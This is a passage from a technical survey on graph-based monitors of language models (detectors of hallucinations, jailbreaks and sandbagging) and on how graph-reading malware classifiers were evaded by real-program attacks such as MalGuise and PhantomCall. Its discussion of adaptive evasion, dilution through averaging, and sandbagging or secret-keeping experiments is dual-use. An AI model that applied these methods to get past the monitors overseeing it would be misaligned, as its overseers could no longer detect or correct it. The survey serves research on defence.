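Their detector combines message passing with attention between distant points, and receives six measures of the whole graph's shape. On average it was 11.53% more accurate than asking Llama whether its own answer was right. This may be a relative gain, since the paper elsewhere describes a rise from 56.5% to 61.6% as a 9% improvement. Asking the model is a fairly weak baseline, and the researchers did not test a probe. Half of the test answers were wrong, so the result gives little idea of how many false alarms the detector would raise where errors are rare. The researchers call the wrong answers "unfaithful", but they labelled them by correctness, so the detector looks for mistakes, as CRV does.

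Frasca and colleagues built CHARM, which detects hallucinations (statements that are false or that the source text doesn't support). Each point in its graph is a token, so it doesn't need transcoders. It connects two tokens if any attention head, when processing one, gives more than a small share of its attention to the other. Each connection carries the attention scores of all heads, and each point can also carry the token's activations from one layer. Running the model already produces the data for this graph, and CHARM classifies the graph in about a millisecond.

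Across five datasets, the better of CHARM's two main versions had AUROCs between 75% and 81%, which was 1 to 4 points above the best probe. The researchers also trained a version without connections, which read the same information about each token but could not pass messages. The connections clearly helped on a dataset of news summaries, where AUROC fell from 75.4% to 70.8% without them. On mathematics it fell only from 81.7% to 80.6%, much as CRV lost little on arithmetic without its topological statistics. Transfer was weak here too. CHARM scored 64% when trained on question answering and tested on summaries, and 66% in the opposite direction.

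Researchers have found similar signals in models that process images as well as text. *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026) used graphs of which neurons tend to be active together, and detected hallucinations better than simple classifiers that saw only the text. The researchers present this as evidence that the graphs are informative, not as a competitive detector. *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports average differences in graph structure between 50 correct and 100 hallucinated answers, but averages can differ even when most individual graphs overlap. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined failures in mathematics, coding and following instructions, and found that no single structural measure sorted them into clearly separate groups. This suggests that a graph's shape is a poor guide to what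 has gone wrong, though this result doesn't show whether it can distinguish failures from successes.

### Detectors of jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model do something its safety training is supposed to prevent. Jailbreak detectors are more relevant to evasion than detectors of arithmetic errors, because a jailbreak involves an adversary.

*GraphShield* (Dong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) represents the flow of information inside a model as a graph whose points combine tokens and layers, and extracts features of both structure and meaning from it. With GraphShield in place, 1.9% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against Llama 2 7B and 7.8% against Vicuna 7B. These rates don't measure how often an attacker could alter a flagged prompt so that it passed. The models also refused 7.1% and 6.8% of harmless prompts, respectively. If one prompt in a thousand were a jailbreak attempt,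 a 7% refusal rate would mean about 70 refused harmless prompts for each attempt.

Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, compared graphs in pairs. Each pair consisted of a harmless prompt and a jailbreak attempt against Llama 2 7B. Three of their measures are static. They record how much the two graphs differ overall, how many features the jailbreak weakens, and how many new features it brings in. The fourth, path rerouting, follows the 20 strongest paths in the harmless prompt's graph. For each path *p*, the researchers multiply the weights of its edges to get a strength *A(p)*, do the same in the jailbreak's graph to get *A′(p)*, and compute the relative change:

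R(p) = |A′(p) − A(p)| / A(p)

If a path has edges of 0.8 and 0.5 on the harmless prompt, its strength is 0.4. If the second edge weakens to 0.2 under the jailbreak, the strength falls to 0.16 and *R* is 0.6. Path rerouting is the average of *R* over the paths.

Of 30 jailbreak attempts, 4 succeeded. Path rerouting correlated with success at 0.46. The static measures had correlations between −0.13 and 0.21, none of them statistically significant. Wagle and colleagues conclude that successful jailbreaks route the computation around safety mechanisms instead of switching them off.

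Four successes are too few to support this. The 95% confidence interval for path rerouting runs from 0.19 to 0.72. The researchers write that it is the only one of the four intervals to exclude zero, but in their table the intervals for two static measures also exclude it, though barely. The number of successes is also uncertain, because the researchers generated only ten tokens of each answer. One of the four successful answers opens like a refusal, though they report that it continues with technical content. When they switched off the three most prominent new features in each successful case, the model still didn't refuse.

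An appendix describes a larger sample of 500 pairs with 42 successes. Path rerouting was exactly zero for every pair. The measure compares only paths that both graphs share, and these graphs had almost no points in common because the harmless and harmful prompts were about unrelated topics. The researchers treat this as a limit on where the method applies. The larger sample therefore neither confirms nor refutes the correlation of 0.46. It also shows a serious weakness in path rerouting as a basis for a monitor, because a computation that has changed completely gets the same score as one that hasn't changed at all. In addition, a monitor in use would see only the prompt that someone sent, with no harmless counterpart to compare it with.

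### Deception and adaptive attacks

The work closest to deliberate deception concerns sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), researchers gave models 400 multiple-choice questions, once with instructions to answer correctly and once with an incentive to answer wrongly. For each condition, they built a graph connecting attention heads that behaved similarly. Within groups of related heads, connections were sparser under sandbagging in every model they tested. In Mistral-24B, for example, average connectivity fell from 0.070 to 0.059. But each graph summarises all 400 answers, so the method can't determine whether a model sandbagged on a particular question. The models were also following a prompt, and a model that sandbagged for its own reasons might do so differently.

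In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) told the small model Qwen3-4B to keep a code word hidden and then asked for it. Using attribution graphs, they picked out by hand 112 features related to secrecy and concealment. Suppressing the ten most common ones made the model reveal the word in every case where it had previously hidden it. This is good evidence that the features affect the behaviour, but the model was following an instruction to keep a secret. They also looked for particular features and did not classify the shape of the graph.

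The most direct test of evasion would be an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the detector. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Guo and colleagues tried one. They measured accuracy on answers the models produced normally, as did Frasca and colleagues in their main experiments. Wagle and colleagues used jailbreak prompts aimed at Llama's safety training, not at the graph measures. In its abstract, *GraphShield* calls its detector robust but mentions no attacker who knew how it worked.

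## Attacks on features and attacks on real programs

Malware researchers have run many of the kinds of adaptive attack that have not yet been tried on structural monitors for AI, but their success rates can mean two different things. In some experiments the attacker changed only the numbers given to the classifier, while in others the attacker had to produce a program that still ran and did its damage. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) sets out this difference formally, and recent attacks on call-graph classifiers, such as *PhantomCall*, still rely on it. Only an attack that produces a working program shows that someone could evade the classifier in practice.

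### From a program to its features

Let *z* be a program and *φ* the feature mapping, which takes each program to the list of numbers that a classifier reads:

x = φ(z)

For a call-graph classifier, *φ* extracts the graph from the program and calculates the graph's fingerprint. The problem space contains all possible programs, and the feature space contains all possible lists of numbers. As before, *f* is the classifier's score and *t* is the threshold.

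In a feature-space attack, the attacker looks for a change *δ* to the numbers such that

f(x + δ) ≤ t, with δ ⊨ Ω.

The sign ⊨ means "satisfies", and *Ω* stands for the feature-space constraints. These might include a limit on the total size of the change, or a rule that the attacker can add certain features but not remove them. In a problem-space attack, the attacker looks for a sequence of transformations *T* that turns *z* into another program, *T(z)*, such that

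f(φ(T(z))) ≤ t, with T(z) ⊨ Γ.

Here *Γ* stands for the constraints on the real program.

An attacker who has found a successful *δ* wants to work backwards from *x + δ* to a program. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection*, call the assumption that this is possible the invertibility assumption. It usually fails for software. Many programs can have the same features. For example, renaming every function leaves the call graph unchanged. *REPLICANT* (2026), which trains attacks on malware detectors, therefore describes feature extraction as lossy. Some lists of feature values also match no program, a problem that *Tarallo* (2025) raises for detectors that read the sequence of system functions a program calls.

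The mapping from programs to features usually can't be differentiated either, because programs change in whole steps. An attacker can't add a fraction of a function call, for example. With images, an attacker can calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the score, then keep moving in the direction that lowers it. This works even though an image classifier's internal features don't determine the image. With programs, the attacker has to search among real transformations, with at best an approximate idea of which changes will lower the score.

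### Four constraints on the altered program

Pierazzi and colleagues sort the requirements on a real altered program into four groups:

- Available transformations are the changes that the attacker can make automatically. An attacker may be able to add code, for example, but not remove any.
- Preserved semantics means that the program still does what the attacker wants it to do.
- Plausibility means that the program looks genuine to a person who inspects it. This is hard to check automatically.
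- Robustness to preprocessing means that the changes survive any clean-up the defender does before classification, such as removing code that never runs. If *A* is a clean-up step, then A(T(z)) = T(z).

In the paper's *Extended Version*, Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) replace the last of these with "absent artifacts", meaning the attack should leave no telltale traces.

Ling, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*, point out that an altered Windows program must still follow the file format, run, and remain malicious. A file can follow the format and still crash, or run without doing any harm. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues define equivalence as passing a chosen set of tests. In their experiments on Android apps, they designed the changes not to affect what the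 app did, then installed and started each altered app, but they could not explore every path through it. Calling an altered program "working" in this literature is therefore a weaker claim than saying it has been proved equivalent to the original.

Meeting the constraints often changes more than the attacker intended. Suppose an attacker wants to add a call to a particular system function because harmless programs tend to have it. The call needs valid inputs and may depend on other code, which brings features of its own. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unplanned changes side-effect features and write them as *η*:

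φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

Side-effect features can raise or lower the score, and the same added code can have different side effects in two different programs. An attacker generally can't calculate them in advance. This explains why, as Ling and colleagues note, a real program found for an evasive list of features may still set off the detector. The program's features match the list only approximately, and the classifier is guaranteed to produce the same result only when they match exactly.

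### A density that deletion cannot reach

In the temperature program described earlier, *main* calls *load* and *report*, and *report* calls *mean*, which gives a density of 0.25. In general, the density of a call graph with *n* functions and *m* calls is

m / (n(n − 1)).

Suppose a classifier flags every call graph with a density above 0.17. In feature space, an attacker can change a density value of 0.25 to 0.17. But if the fingerprint also includes the numbers of functions and calls, and these stay at four and three, no graph matches the new fingerprint. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) treats such dependencies between features, including ratios, as constraints that an attack must satisfy. CRV's fingerprint for AI also has such dependencies, because it includes both density and the number of points.

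An attacker who respected the formula could reduce the number of calls to two, giving a density of 2/12, or about 0.17. Such a graph can exist, but it can't belong to a working version of this program if the attacker can only delete calls. The program needs the call to *load* to get data, the call to *mean* to compute the average, and the call to *report* to print anything. Deletion alone therefore can't bring the density below 3/12, or 0.25, without breaking the program.

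More freedom helps, but other constraints still apply. The programmer could copy the instructions of *mean* into *report* and delete the call between them. The program would still print the average, with four functions and two calls. But nothing would call *mean* any more, and if a clean-up step removed it, three functions and two calls would remain. The density would then be 2/6, or 0.33, higher than at the start.

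Adding functions does lower the density. If *main* also called two new functions that had no effect on the result, there would be six functions and five calls, with a density of 5/30, or 0.17. This assumes that the clean-up step doesn't recognise the new functions as useless. It also changes everything else in the fingerprint, including a simple measure of centrality, the share of the other functions that *main* calls:

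| Version | Functions | Calls | Density | Share called by *main* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.67 | Prints the average |
| Only the density changed | 4 | 3 | 0.17 | 0.67 | No such graph |
| Call to *mean* deleted | 4 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.67 | No average |
| Two functions added | 6 | 5 | 0.17 | 0.80 | Prints the average |

In the table's feature order, the attacker wanted *δ* = (0, 0, −0.08, 0) but also got the side effects *η* = (2, 2, 0, 0.13). A classifier that used only density would label the last version benign, but one that had learned to associate malware with a single dominant function might give it a higher malware score than the original.

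### When an evading program exists

Pierazzi and colleagues prove two theorems about when a problem-space attack is possible. The first gives a necessary condition, which is that a feature-space attack must exist too:

if some T has T(z) ⊨ Γ and f(φ(T(z))) ≤ t, then some δ has δ ⊨ Ω and f(x + δ) ≤ t.

This holds because an evading program has features of its own, and the difference between these and the original features is a change *δ* that succeeds. The proof assumes that *Ω* permits every feature change that a real transformation can cause. In the paper this is true by definition, because the constraints on real programs determine the constraints on features. It stops being true when an experimenter chooses *Ω* by hand, for example by allowing at most 20 changed features, as one earlier attack on Android malware did. A real program might then evade the classifier by changing 50 features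 even though no change to 20 or fewer would work. The theorem also concerns whether a feature attack exists, so failing to find one does not prove that real programs cannot evade the classifier.

The second theorem gives a sufficient condition. An evading program is guaranteed to exist if a feature-space attack exists and, in addition,

for every δ ⊨ Ω, some T has T(z) ⊨ Γ and φ(T(z)) = x + δ.

The attacker must be able to produce every permitted combination of features in a working program without side effects. This is a reasonable assumption for images, because an attacker can set each pixel separately. It fails for the temperature program, where density can't change while the two counts stay the same.

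The condition is stronger than an attack needs, since one successful *δ* that a real program could produce would be enough. Pierazzi and colleagues require it for every *δ* because an attacker may not know which transformation produces a particular *δ*. They add that if the condition holds for only some features, the attacker can restrict the search to those.

Most software falls between the two theorems: some feature-space attack exists, but the attacker can't set the features at will. What matters then is the set of feature changes that real manipulations can produce. Li and colleagues define such a set, which for a single program can be written as

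M(z) = {φ(T(z)) − x : T(z) ⊨ Γ}.

An evading program exists exactly when this set contains a *δ* for which f(x + δ) ≤ t. In practice the set is usually too large to list, and it may contain no such *δ*. *Phantomware* (2026), a paper on generating artificial malware to train detectors, points out that no attack algorithm can succeed in that case. If a programmer can only delete calls from the temperature program, the set contains no change except zero, so the programmer can't evade a classifier that flags the original. Evading the same classifier becomes possible if the programmer can also add functions. Li and colleagues similarly conclude from their survey of the field that the success of practical attacks depends largely on how freely the attacker can change the real program.

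### How feature-space tests mislead

A feature-space test can overstate the danger by counting successes that no program could reproduce. In *Examining Adversarial Learning against Graph-based IoT Malware Detection Systems*, Abusnaina, Khormali and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on 23 features of control-flow graphs from software for internet-connected devices. The features included density, centrality and the numbers of points and connections. Four of six standard feature-space attacks succeeded 100% of the time, and the other two succeeded 86% and 99.8% of the time. The attack that changed the fewest features altered four of the 23 on average. Adding one point to a real graph changes the point count, the density and usually several centrality measures, so many of the altered sets of feature values probably didn't match any possible graph.

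Abusnaina and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks don't guarantee a working program. When they instead combined the malware with a harmless program in a way meant to keep the malware working, the success rate ranged from 8% to 100%, depending on the size of the harmless program. The classifier was easy to evade, but the feature-space results did not show how much an attacker would have to add. *ML-based IoT Malware Detection Under Adversarial Settings* (2021) also reports feature-space attacks on control-flow graphs, and states that these attacks could not yield practical programs.

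A competition for Android malware detectors tested the same systems against both kinds of attack. The detectors mostly read which components an app contains, such as permissions, and not the shape of a graph. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) reports that its own detector caught 78% of unaltered malware. This fell to 20% when an attacker could change up to 100 features directly, but stayed at 78% when the attacker had to alter real apps under the same limit. For DREBIN, an older detector, the detection rate fell from 77% to zero under the feature attack and to 4% under the real-app attack, so the feature attack overstated DREBIN's weakness only slightly.

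The large gap for *DeepTrust* is also hard to interpret. The feature-space attacker knew which features the detector used and could query it without limit, while the attacker who altered real apps knew neither the model nor its features. Some of the gap may come from this difference in knowledge, but the competition results don't show how much.

Feature-space tests can also understate the danger because they usually limit the size of the change. The limit makes sense for images, which should still look the same to a person. Altered malware has to work and look plausible, but it doesn't have to resemble the original. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) notes that just by adding useless content to a program, an attacker can change almost any feature that is extracted without running it.

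Sec-SVM is a hardened version of DREBIN that spreads its reliance over more features, so that an attacker has to change more of them. By that measure, it is more robust than DREBIN. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked both classifiers with full knowledge of how they worked, adding only code from harmless apps. They still evaded both classifiers with every app that their software altered without an error. Errors ruled out between 10% and 27% of the apps, depending on the setting.

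Evading Sec-SVM did take more feature changes than evading DREBIN. But the apps altered to evade Sec-SVM were similar in size and other general statistics to those altered to evade DREBIN, and most alterations for either took less than 100 seconds. The extra changes were therefore not much of an obstacle, and counting feature changes had made Sec-SVM look safer than it was.

Researchers count features partly because it is hard to measure how much a real program has changed. Li and colleagues trace this practice to what they call the smoothness assumption, that a small change to a program which preserves its behaviour will also change its features only slightly. Even if this is true, it doesn't follow that a large change in the features takes a lot of work.

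## How malware classifiers that read program graphs were evaded

Between 2018 and 2026, researchers evaded every graph-reading malware classifier discussed below, and most of the altered programs they tested still behaved as before. In the later attacks, attackers who saw only the classifier's scores or verdicts usually got more than nine in ten flagged programs past it. Which attacks worked depended largely on what information each classifier took from a program's graph.

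### What the classifiers compute

MaMaDroid, a detector for Android apps, looks at which kinds of function tend to follow which others. Onwuzurike, Mariconti and colleagues (2017), in *MaMaDroid*, describe how it follows the possible sequences of calls through an app's call graph and replaces each function's name with the name of a broader group. The coarsest setting has 11 groups, called families, with names such as *java* and *android*. For every pair of groups, MaMaDroid computes a transition probability:

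P<sub>jk</sub> = O<sub>jk</sub> / (O<sub>j1</sub> + O<sub>j2</sub> + … + O<sub>jn</sub>)

Here *O<sub>jk</sub>* is the number of times a call to group *k* follows a call to group *j*, and *n* is the number of groups. Sorting functions into 11 families gives 11 × 11 = 121 probabilities, which serve as the graph fingerprint. A finer grouping into 340 packages gives 115,600. MaMaDroid scored up to 0.99 out of 1 on the F-measure, which combines precision and detection rate.

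Onwuzurike and colleagues argued that their design would also resist evasion, because added calls would barely change the probabilities. This is true only if the added calls are few or follow the existing pattern. Suppose 8 of an app's 10 transitions from *java* functions go to *android* functions, a probability of 0.8. Adding 30 transitions from *java* to other families would lower the probability to 8/40, or 0.2, without removing any original call.

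Later classifiers learn their own summary of the graph. MalGraph, a detector for Windows programs, uses two graph neural networks. The first turns each function's control-flow graph into a list of numbers. The second uses these lists as the points of the call graph, passes messages between functions that call each other, and pools all the functions into one list for the whole program. Ling, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, found that MalGraph detected 99.3% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%, and 92.8% at a rate of 0.1%. Magic, which reads only control-flow graphs, was nearly as accurate in their tests.

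SAFE+GNN reads only the call graph. The *PhantomCall* researchers trained it for their own experiments, on 16,000 programs, and it classified 95% of test programs correctly. Each function enters the graph as a list of 100 numbers computed from its instructions. After three rounds of message passing, the network averages the functions' lists *h<sub>1</sub>* to *h<sub>n</sub>*:

h = (h<sub>1</sub> + h<sub>2</sub> + … + h<sub>n</sub>) / n

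It bases its verdict on this average alone, so a function that steals passwords has the same weight as one that does nothing.

### Attacks on Android call graphs

A year after MaMaDroid's extended paper, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Android HIV*, cut MaMaDroid's detection rate from 96% to 1% in the case most favourable to the attacker. They altered real apps, and could add calls but not remove any. Before the attack, 4% to 11% of malicious apps passed MaMaDroid's coarse setting. An attacker who knew only the features got 10% to 75% past it, depending on the type of classifier and the attack method. An attacker who also had the training data and could query the detector got 76% to 99% past it.

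Some of this success came from a flaw in how MaMaDroid sorts functions into groups, which a simple filter could have corrected. When Chen and colleagues used only changes that would survive such a filter, the evasion rate fell from 99% to 59%. They checked that the altered apps could be installed and started on a phone, but assumed without testing that the malicious functions still worked.

The finer setting didn't stop the attack either. In one comparison, with a well-informed attacker, evasion rose from 89% at the coarse setting to 100% at the fine one. The attacker had to add far more calls at the fine setting, an average of 814 per app compared with 35, but software added them automatically, so this was a weak obstacle.

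The next attacks used a wider range of changes. *Structural Attack against Graph Based Android Malware Detection* (2021) reports experiments on more than 30,000 apps, with a success rate above 90% in feature space and up to 100% in most cases with real apps. Combining several kinds of change worked better than relying on one. *MalPurifier* (2023) classes the 2021 attack as white-box, meaning the attacker knows the classifier's internals. *MANIS*, an earlier white-box attack on classifiers that take a whole graph as input, caused 72.2% of cases to be misclassified.

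In *MaMaDroid 2.0*, Berger, Mariconti and colleagues (2022) then tested three attacks on MaMaDroid itself, which Mariconti had helped create. The attacks altered real apps and required knowledge of the features and, in some cases, the training data. Detection fell to 0% for most of the six types of classifier tested. A new version that also used features from outside the graph detected more than 90% of the same attacks.

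These attackers all knew a good deal about their target. *Black-box Adversarial Example Attack towards FCG Based Android Malware Detection* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) assumes an attacker without most of that knowledge. The attacker knows that the detector reads a function call graph (FCG) but not how finely it groups the functions, and sees only a verdict of benign or malicious. The paper's attack, BagAmmo, can add calls but not remove any, and the added calls must remain after a clean-up that deletes code that can never run.

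The researchers tested the attack on 32 classifiers built from MaMaDroid, from a related system called APIGraph, and from a graph neural network. They used 100 malicious apps that had been correctly flagged. All 100 apps evaded 30 of the classifiers, and 99 evaded each of the other two. On average, the attack added between 1% and 21% to the number of connections in the graph and took 7 to 19 rounds of interaction with the classifier.

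More accurate classifiers were no harder to evade. When the researchers trained MaMaDroid on data covering longer and longer periods, its accuracy on apps from the following year rose from 92.9% to 95.5%, but BagAmmo's success rate stayed at 100%. There is less evidence that the altered apps still worked. The researchers ran 50 of them alongside the originals in an emulator and saw no difference in behaviour.

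### From Android to Windows

MalGuise, an attack that Ling and colleagues published in 2024, also evaded classifiers of compiled Windows programs, which are harder to alter without breaking. The attacker knows that the classifier reads a graph, and sees either the classifier's score or only its verdict. The attack adds blocks and connections to the program's control-flow graph, increasing the program's size by at most 5%.

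On 10,000 malicious programs, MalGuise succeeded about 97% of the time against MalGraph and 99% against Magic. Its success rates were almost the same without access to the classifier's score. More than 98% of the successful alterations involved four or fewer blocks of the original program. Against MalConv, a classifier that reads a file's raw bytes rather than a graph, MalGuise at first succeeded 34% of the time at a false positive rate of 1%. After the researchers tuned the attack to MalConv, it succeeded 98% of the time.

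Ling and colleagues also checked behaviour more thoroughly than the Android studies had. They ran the original and altered programs in a sandbox, an isolated test system, and compared the sequences of Windows functions each program called. Malware can behave differently from one run to the next, so they allowed for the differences between two runs of the same program. By this measure, 92% to 93% of the evading files they checked kept their behaviour, compared with 39% to 51% for an earlier attack that rewrote a file's bytes.

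The researchers set the allowance near the top of the range, where the most variable programs lie, so a program could change somewhat and still count as unchanged. Some malware also behaves differently outside a sandbox, which a sandbox test can't show.

### The PhantomCall results

*PhantomCall*, the latest of these studies (2026), describes an attack that changes both the call graph and the control-flow graph. The attacker sees only the classifier's verdict and score. The researchers took malware collected in 2025, removed programs that were already packed (compressed or encrypted, then unpacked when run), and kept only those that each classifier flagged. They compared PhantomCall with MalGuise and with SRL, an older feature-space attack on control-flow graphs.

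| Classifier | What it reads | Attacker sees | False positive rate | PhantomCall, best version | MalGuise | SRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalGraph | Both graphs | Score and verdict | 0.1% | 96.8% | 91.1% | 51.8% |
| MalGraph | Both graphs | Score and verdict | 1% | 96.9% | 82.2% | 30.1% |
| SAFE+GNN | Call graph | Score and verdict | 0.1% | 97.4% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| SAFE+GNN | Call graph | Score and verdict | 1% | 85.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
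| MalConv | Raw bytes | Score and verdict | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | Not applicable |
| MalConv | Raw bytes | Score and verdict | 1% | 99.5% | 97.1% | Not applicable |

The percentages in the last three columns are attack success rates. Most are higher at the 0.1% false positive rate because the threshold is higher there, so an attacker doesn't have to lower a program's score as far. An operator who raises the threshold to bother fewer honest users therefore makes evasion easier.

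PhantomCall usually succeeded even on programs that the classifier had called malware with high confidence, so borderline cases don't explain the results. It succeeded on 84.5% to 100% of programs classified with at least 95% confidence, and on 81% to 86% of those that MalGraph classified with at least 99.9% confidence.

The researchers checked behaviour much as Ling and colleagues had. Of the 1,706 evading files they evaluated, 147 did not keep their behaviour. The share that did ranged from 86% to 97%, depending on the classifier and threshold. Many of the failed programs read data from a fixed position in their own file, and the alteration had moved that data.

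The success rates in the table count files that passed the classifier, including some that no longer worked. For the two graph classifiers, multiplying each rate by the matching share of files that kept their behaviour suggests that about 82% to 91% of the altered malware both evaded detection and still worked. This estimate is rough because the researchers checked only a sample and excluded programs with very little activity to compare.

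Success rates depend on the malware and on who runs the test. MalGuise evaded MalGraph about 97% of the time in its creators' experiments, but only 82% to 91% of the time in the PhantomCall study. SRL did much better in the PhantomCall study than in the 2024 study, where its success rates on MalGraph were 2.4% and 19.6%. The PhantomCall researchers rebuilt SRL because its author didn't reply to them, and they used different search limits. Small differences between attacks from different studies therefore mean little, but the gap on SAFE+GNN, between 85% or more and less than 2%, is too large to dismiss.

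### Search, and the kind of change

Packing tools change much of a file, but they rarely evaded these classifiers. In the PhantomCall experiments, two common packers, UPX and Enigma, got at most 3.8% of flagged programs past MalGraph or MalConv. Packing can hide the boundaries between functions, which leaves MalGraph with a degenerate graph that it scores as highly suspicious. PhantomCall's successful alterations against either classifier typically added less than 0.5% to a file's size.

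One explanation is that PhantomCall searches for changes that lower the classifier's score, while a packer alters the program without regard to the classifier. To test this, the researchers replaced the repeated search with a single set of random choices. The attack's success rate against MalGraph fell from 96% to 48% at the stricter threshold, and from 94% to 42% at the looser one, so search accounted for about half of its success. In BagAmmo's tests on Android, random additions also did worse than any of the guided methods.

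But 42% to 48% is more than ten times the packers' success rate on MalGraph. Changes of the right kind often worked even when nobody had fitted them to the classifier. Search made a large difference, but it doesn't explain the whole gap between PhantomCall and ordinary packing.

Packers did work in some tests. In Ling and colleagues' tests, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, UPX got 39.8% of flagged programs past Magic and Enigma got 29% past it. At a rate of 1%, neither packer got more than 3.3% past Magic or MalGraph. An operator who relied on the low figures from PhantomCall could underestimate how often an untargeted disguise would work against a different classifier with a strict threshold.

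More elaborate changes did not generally work better, since success depended on whether a change altered the particular numbers that the classifier used. When the PhantomCall researchers gave the added functions a more complex structure of calls among themselves, success fell from 94% to 89% on MalGraph and from 85% to 51% on SAFE+GNN, both at a false positive rate of 1%. They suggest that the extra structure made the added functions recognisable as a group. A more elaborate search also did worse than a simple one on SAFE+GNN, succeeding 64.5% of the time compared with 85%.

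### From one kind of graph to another

MalGuise's failure against SAFE+GNN shows how specific an attack can be. It succeeded less than 2% of the time, even though the researchers ran its search again with SAFE+GNN as the target instead of reusing files that had evaded MalGraph. MalGuise changes how control moves inside functions but leaves the call graph almost as it was, so it had little influence over a classifier built on the call graph.

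Without its call-graph changes, PhantomCall failed in the same way. It evaded SAFE+GNN 0.9% of the time at the stricter threshold and 0.1% at the looser one, compared with 97.4% and 85% for the full attack. This is stronger evidence than the comparison with MalGuise, because the two versions of PhantomCall otherwise used the same method. On MalGraph, which reads both graphs, removing the call-graph changes lowered success by only 7 to 10 percentage points.

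In the 2024 results, SRL, which was designed to attack Magic, succeeded against it 86.8% of the time at a false positive rate of 0.1%, but only 19.6% of the time against MalGraph. Ling and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that MalGraph also reads the call graph. Reading both kinds of graph did not protect MalGraph from MalGuise, which evaded it about 97% of the time.

PhantomCall did not transfer automatically either. With the volume of changes that sufficed for MalGraph, the attack's success rate on SAFE+GNN was 3.8%. It reached 84% on the same sample of programs only after the researchers greatly increased the volume. An attacker who could not query SAFE+GNN would have had little reason to make that adjustment. Failure to transfer can therefore protect a classifier, but much less so when the attacker can test against it and adjust the attack.

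Commercial antivirus products are a more realistic example of a target that the attacker hasn't tested against. PhantomCall tested antivirus scanners on 5,029 files that had evaded MalGraph or MalConv. Three commercial products missed 14% to 18% of them, and 15% to 16% of a similar set from MalGuise. These products also use evidence that neither attack changes, such as the text in a file and the system functions it imports. ClamAV, a free scanner that relies on signatures, missed about three quarters of each set.

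In 2024, Ling and colleagues reported success rates of 11% to 75% for MalGuise against five antivirus products, including more than 70% against one from Microsoft. In the 2026 test, Microsoft Defender missed only 16% of the MalGuise files. Ling and colleagues appear to have run their search against each product directly, while the later study scanned files made for other targets. The Microsoft products and the dates also differed, so it isn't clear how much of the gap is due to the difference in search. None of these figures measures how well the graph-reading part of a commercial product would do by itself.

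The evidence on whether attacks transfer between graph types is limited. SAFE+GNN is a single classifier, built by the same people who tested the attack. On Android, BagAmmo evaded 32 classifiers, but all started from the same kind of graph. The results support the fairly modest conclusion that an attack is likely to fail if it can't change what the classifier reads.

### Averaging over functions

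SAFE+GNN's averaging gave PhantomCall a direct way to influence the verdict. Suppose a program has *n* functions whose lists have the average *u*, and someone adds *k* functions whose lists have the average *v*. If message passing left the original lists unchanged, the new average would be

h = (n u + k v) / (n + k).

If 3,000 functions were added to a program with 1,000, the original functions would supply only a quarter of the average. The malicious functions would all still be there, but they would have less weight in that average. MaMaDroid's probabilities have a similar weakness, because added calls increase the total it divides by.

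The experiments fit this explanation. In a sample of 209 programs, PhantomCall's success rate against SAFE+GNN rose from 3.8% to 84.2% as the researchers added more functions. The added code grew from 2.7% to 15.3% of the original file's size. The content of the functions also mattered, since padding them with more instructions made the attack less successful.

Max pooling, which MalGraph uses to combine functions, can be weaker than averaging. It takes the largest value at each position across all the functions' lists. If three functions have the values 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 at one position, the maximum is 0.5 and the average is about 0.33. Adding a function with a value of 0.9 raises the maximum to 0.9 but the average only to about 0.48. Under max pooling, a single unusual function can change the summary, however large the program is.

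This may be why evading MalGraph took smaller changes. Most successful attacks on it changed one place in the original program and added a few functions, while attacks on SAFE+GNN added thousands at each place they changed. With the simple search, attacks on SAFE+GNN typically increased file size by 5% at the stricter threshold and 16.5% at the looser one. The two classifiers differ in other ways, including their training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pooling, but it does show that a classifier without averaging can be at least as easy to evade as one that averages.

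Both methods share a more basic weakness: functions with no effect on a program's behaviour still contribute to its summary. The PhantomCall researchers suggest that a network that learned to weight relevant functions more heavily might be harder to influence by adding many irrelevant ones. They did not test this, and they also propose looking for changes that would target the learned weights.

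## What hardening the classifiers achieved

In the most successful experiment described here, retraining a malware classifier cut the attack success rate from 74% to zero. Gains this large depended on the defender knowing which changes the attacker could make, and they shrank when the attacker could make new ones. Hardening worked less well for classifiers that read program graphs. After light retraining against the PhantomCall attack, the attack still succeeded between 26% and 83% of the time.

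### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training means training a classifier on malware that someone has altered to evade it, with the correct label attached. Ordinary training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, *θ*, until its scores fit the labels in the training data. Adversarial training adjusts them to fit the worst permitted version of each program:

min<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>(z, y)</sub> [ max<sub>T(z) ⊨ Γ</sub> L(f<sub>θ</sub>(φ(T(z))), y) ]

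As before, *T(z)* is an altered version of the program *z*, *φ* extracts its features, and *Γ* stands for the constraints on real programs. The loss *L* measures how far the score is from the correct label *y*, and *E* is the average over the training data. The attacker tries to maximize the loss, and the defender tries to minimize it.

Suppose a classifier gives a malicious program a score of 0.9, and gives three permitted variants of it 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Ordinary training uses only the original program, so there is little error to correct. Adversarial training finds the variant that scores 0.3, trains the classifier to score it higher, and then repeats the process with whichever variant now scores lowest.

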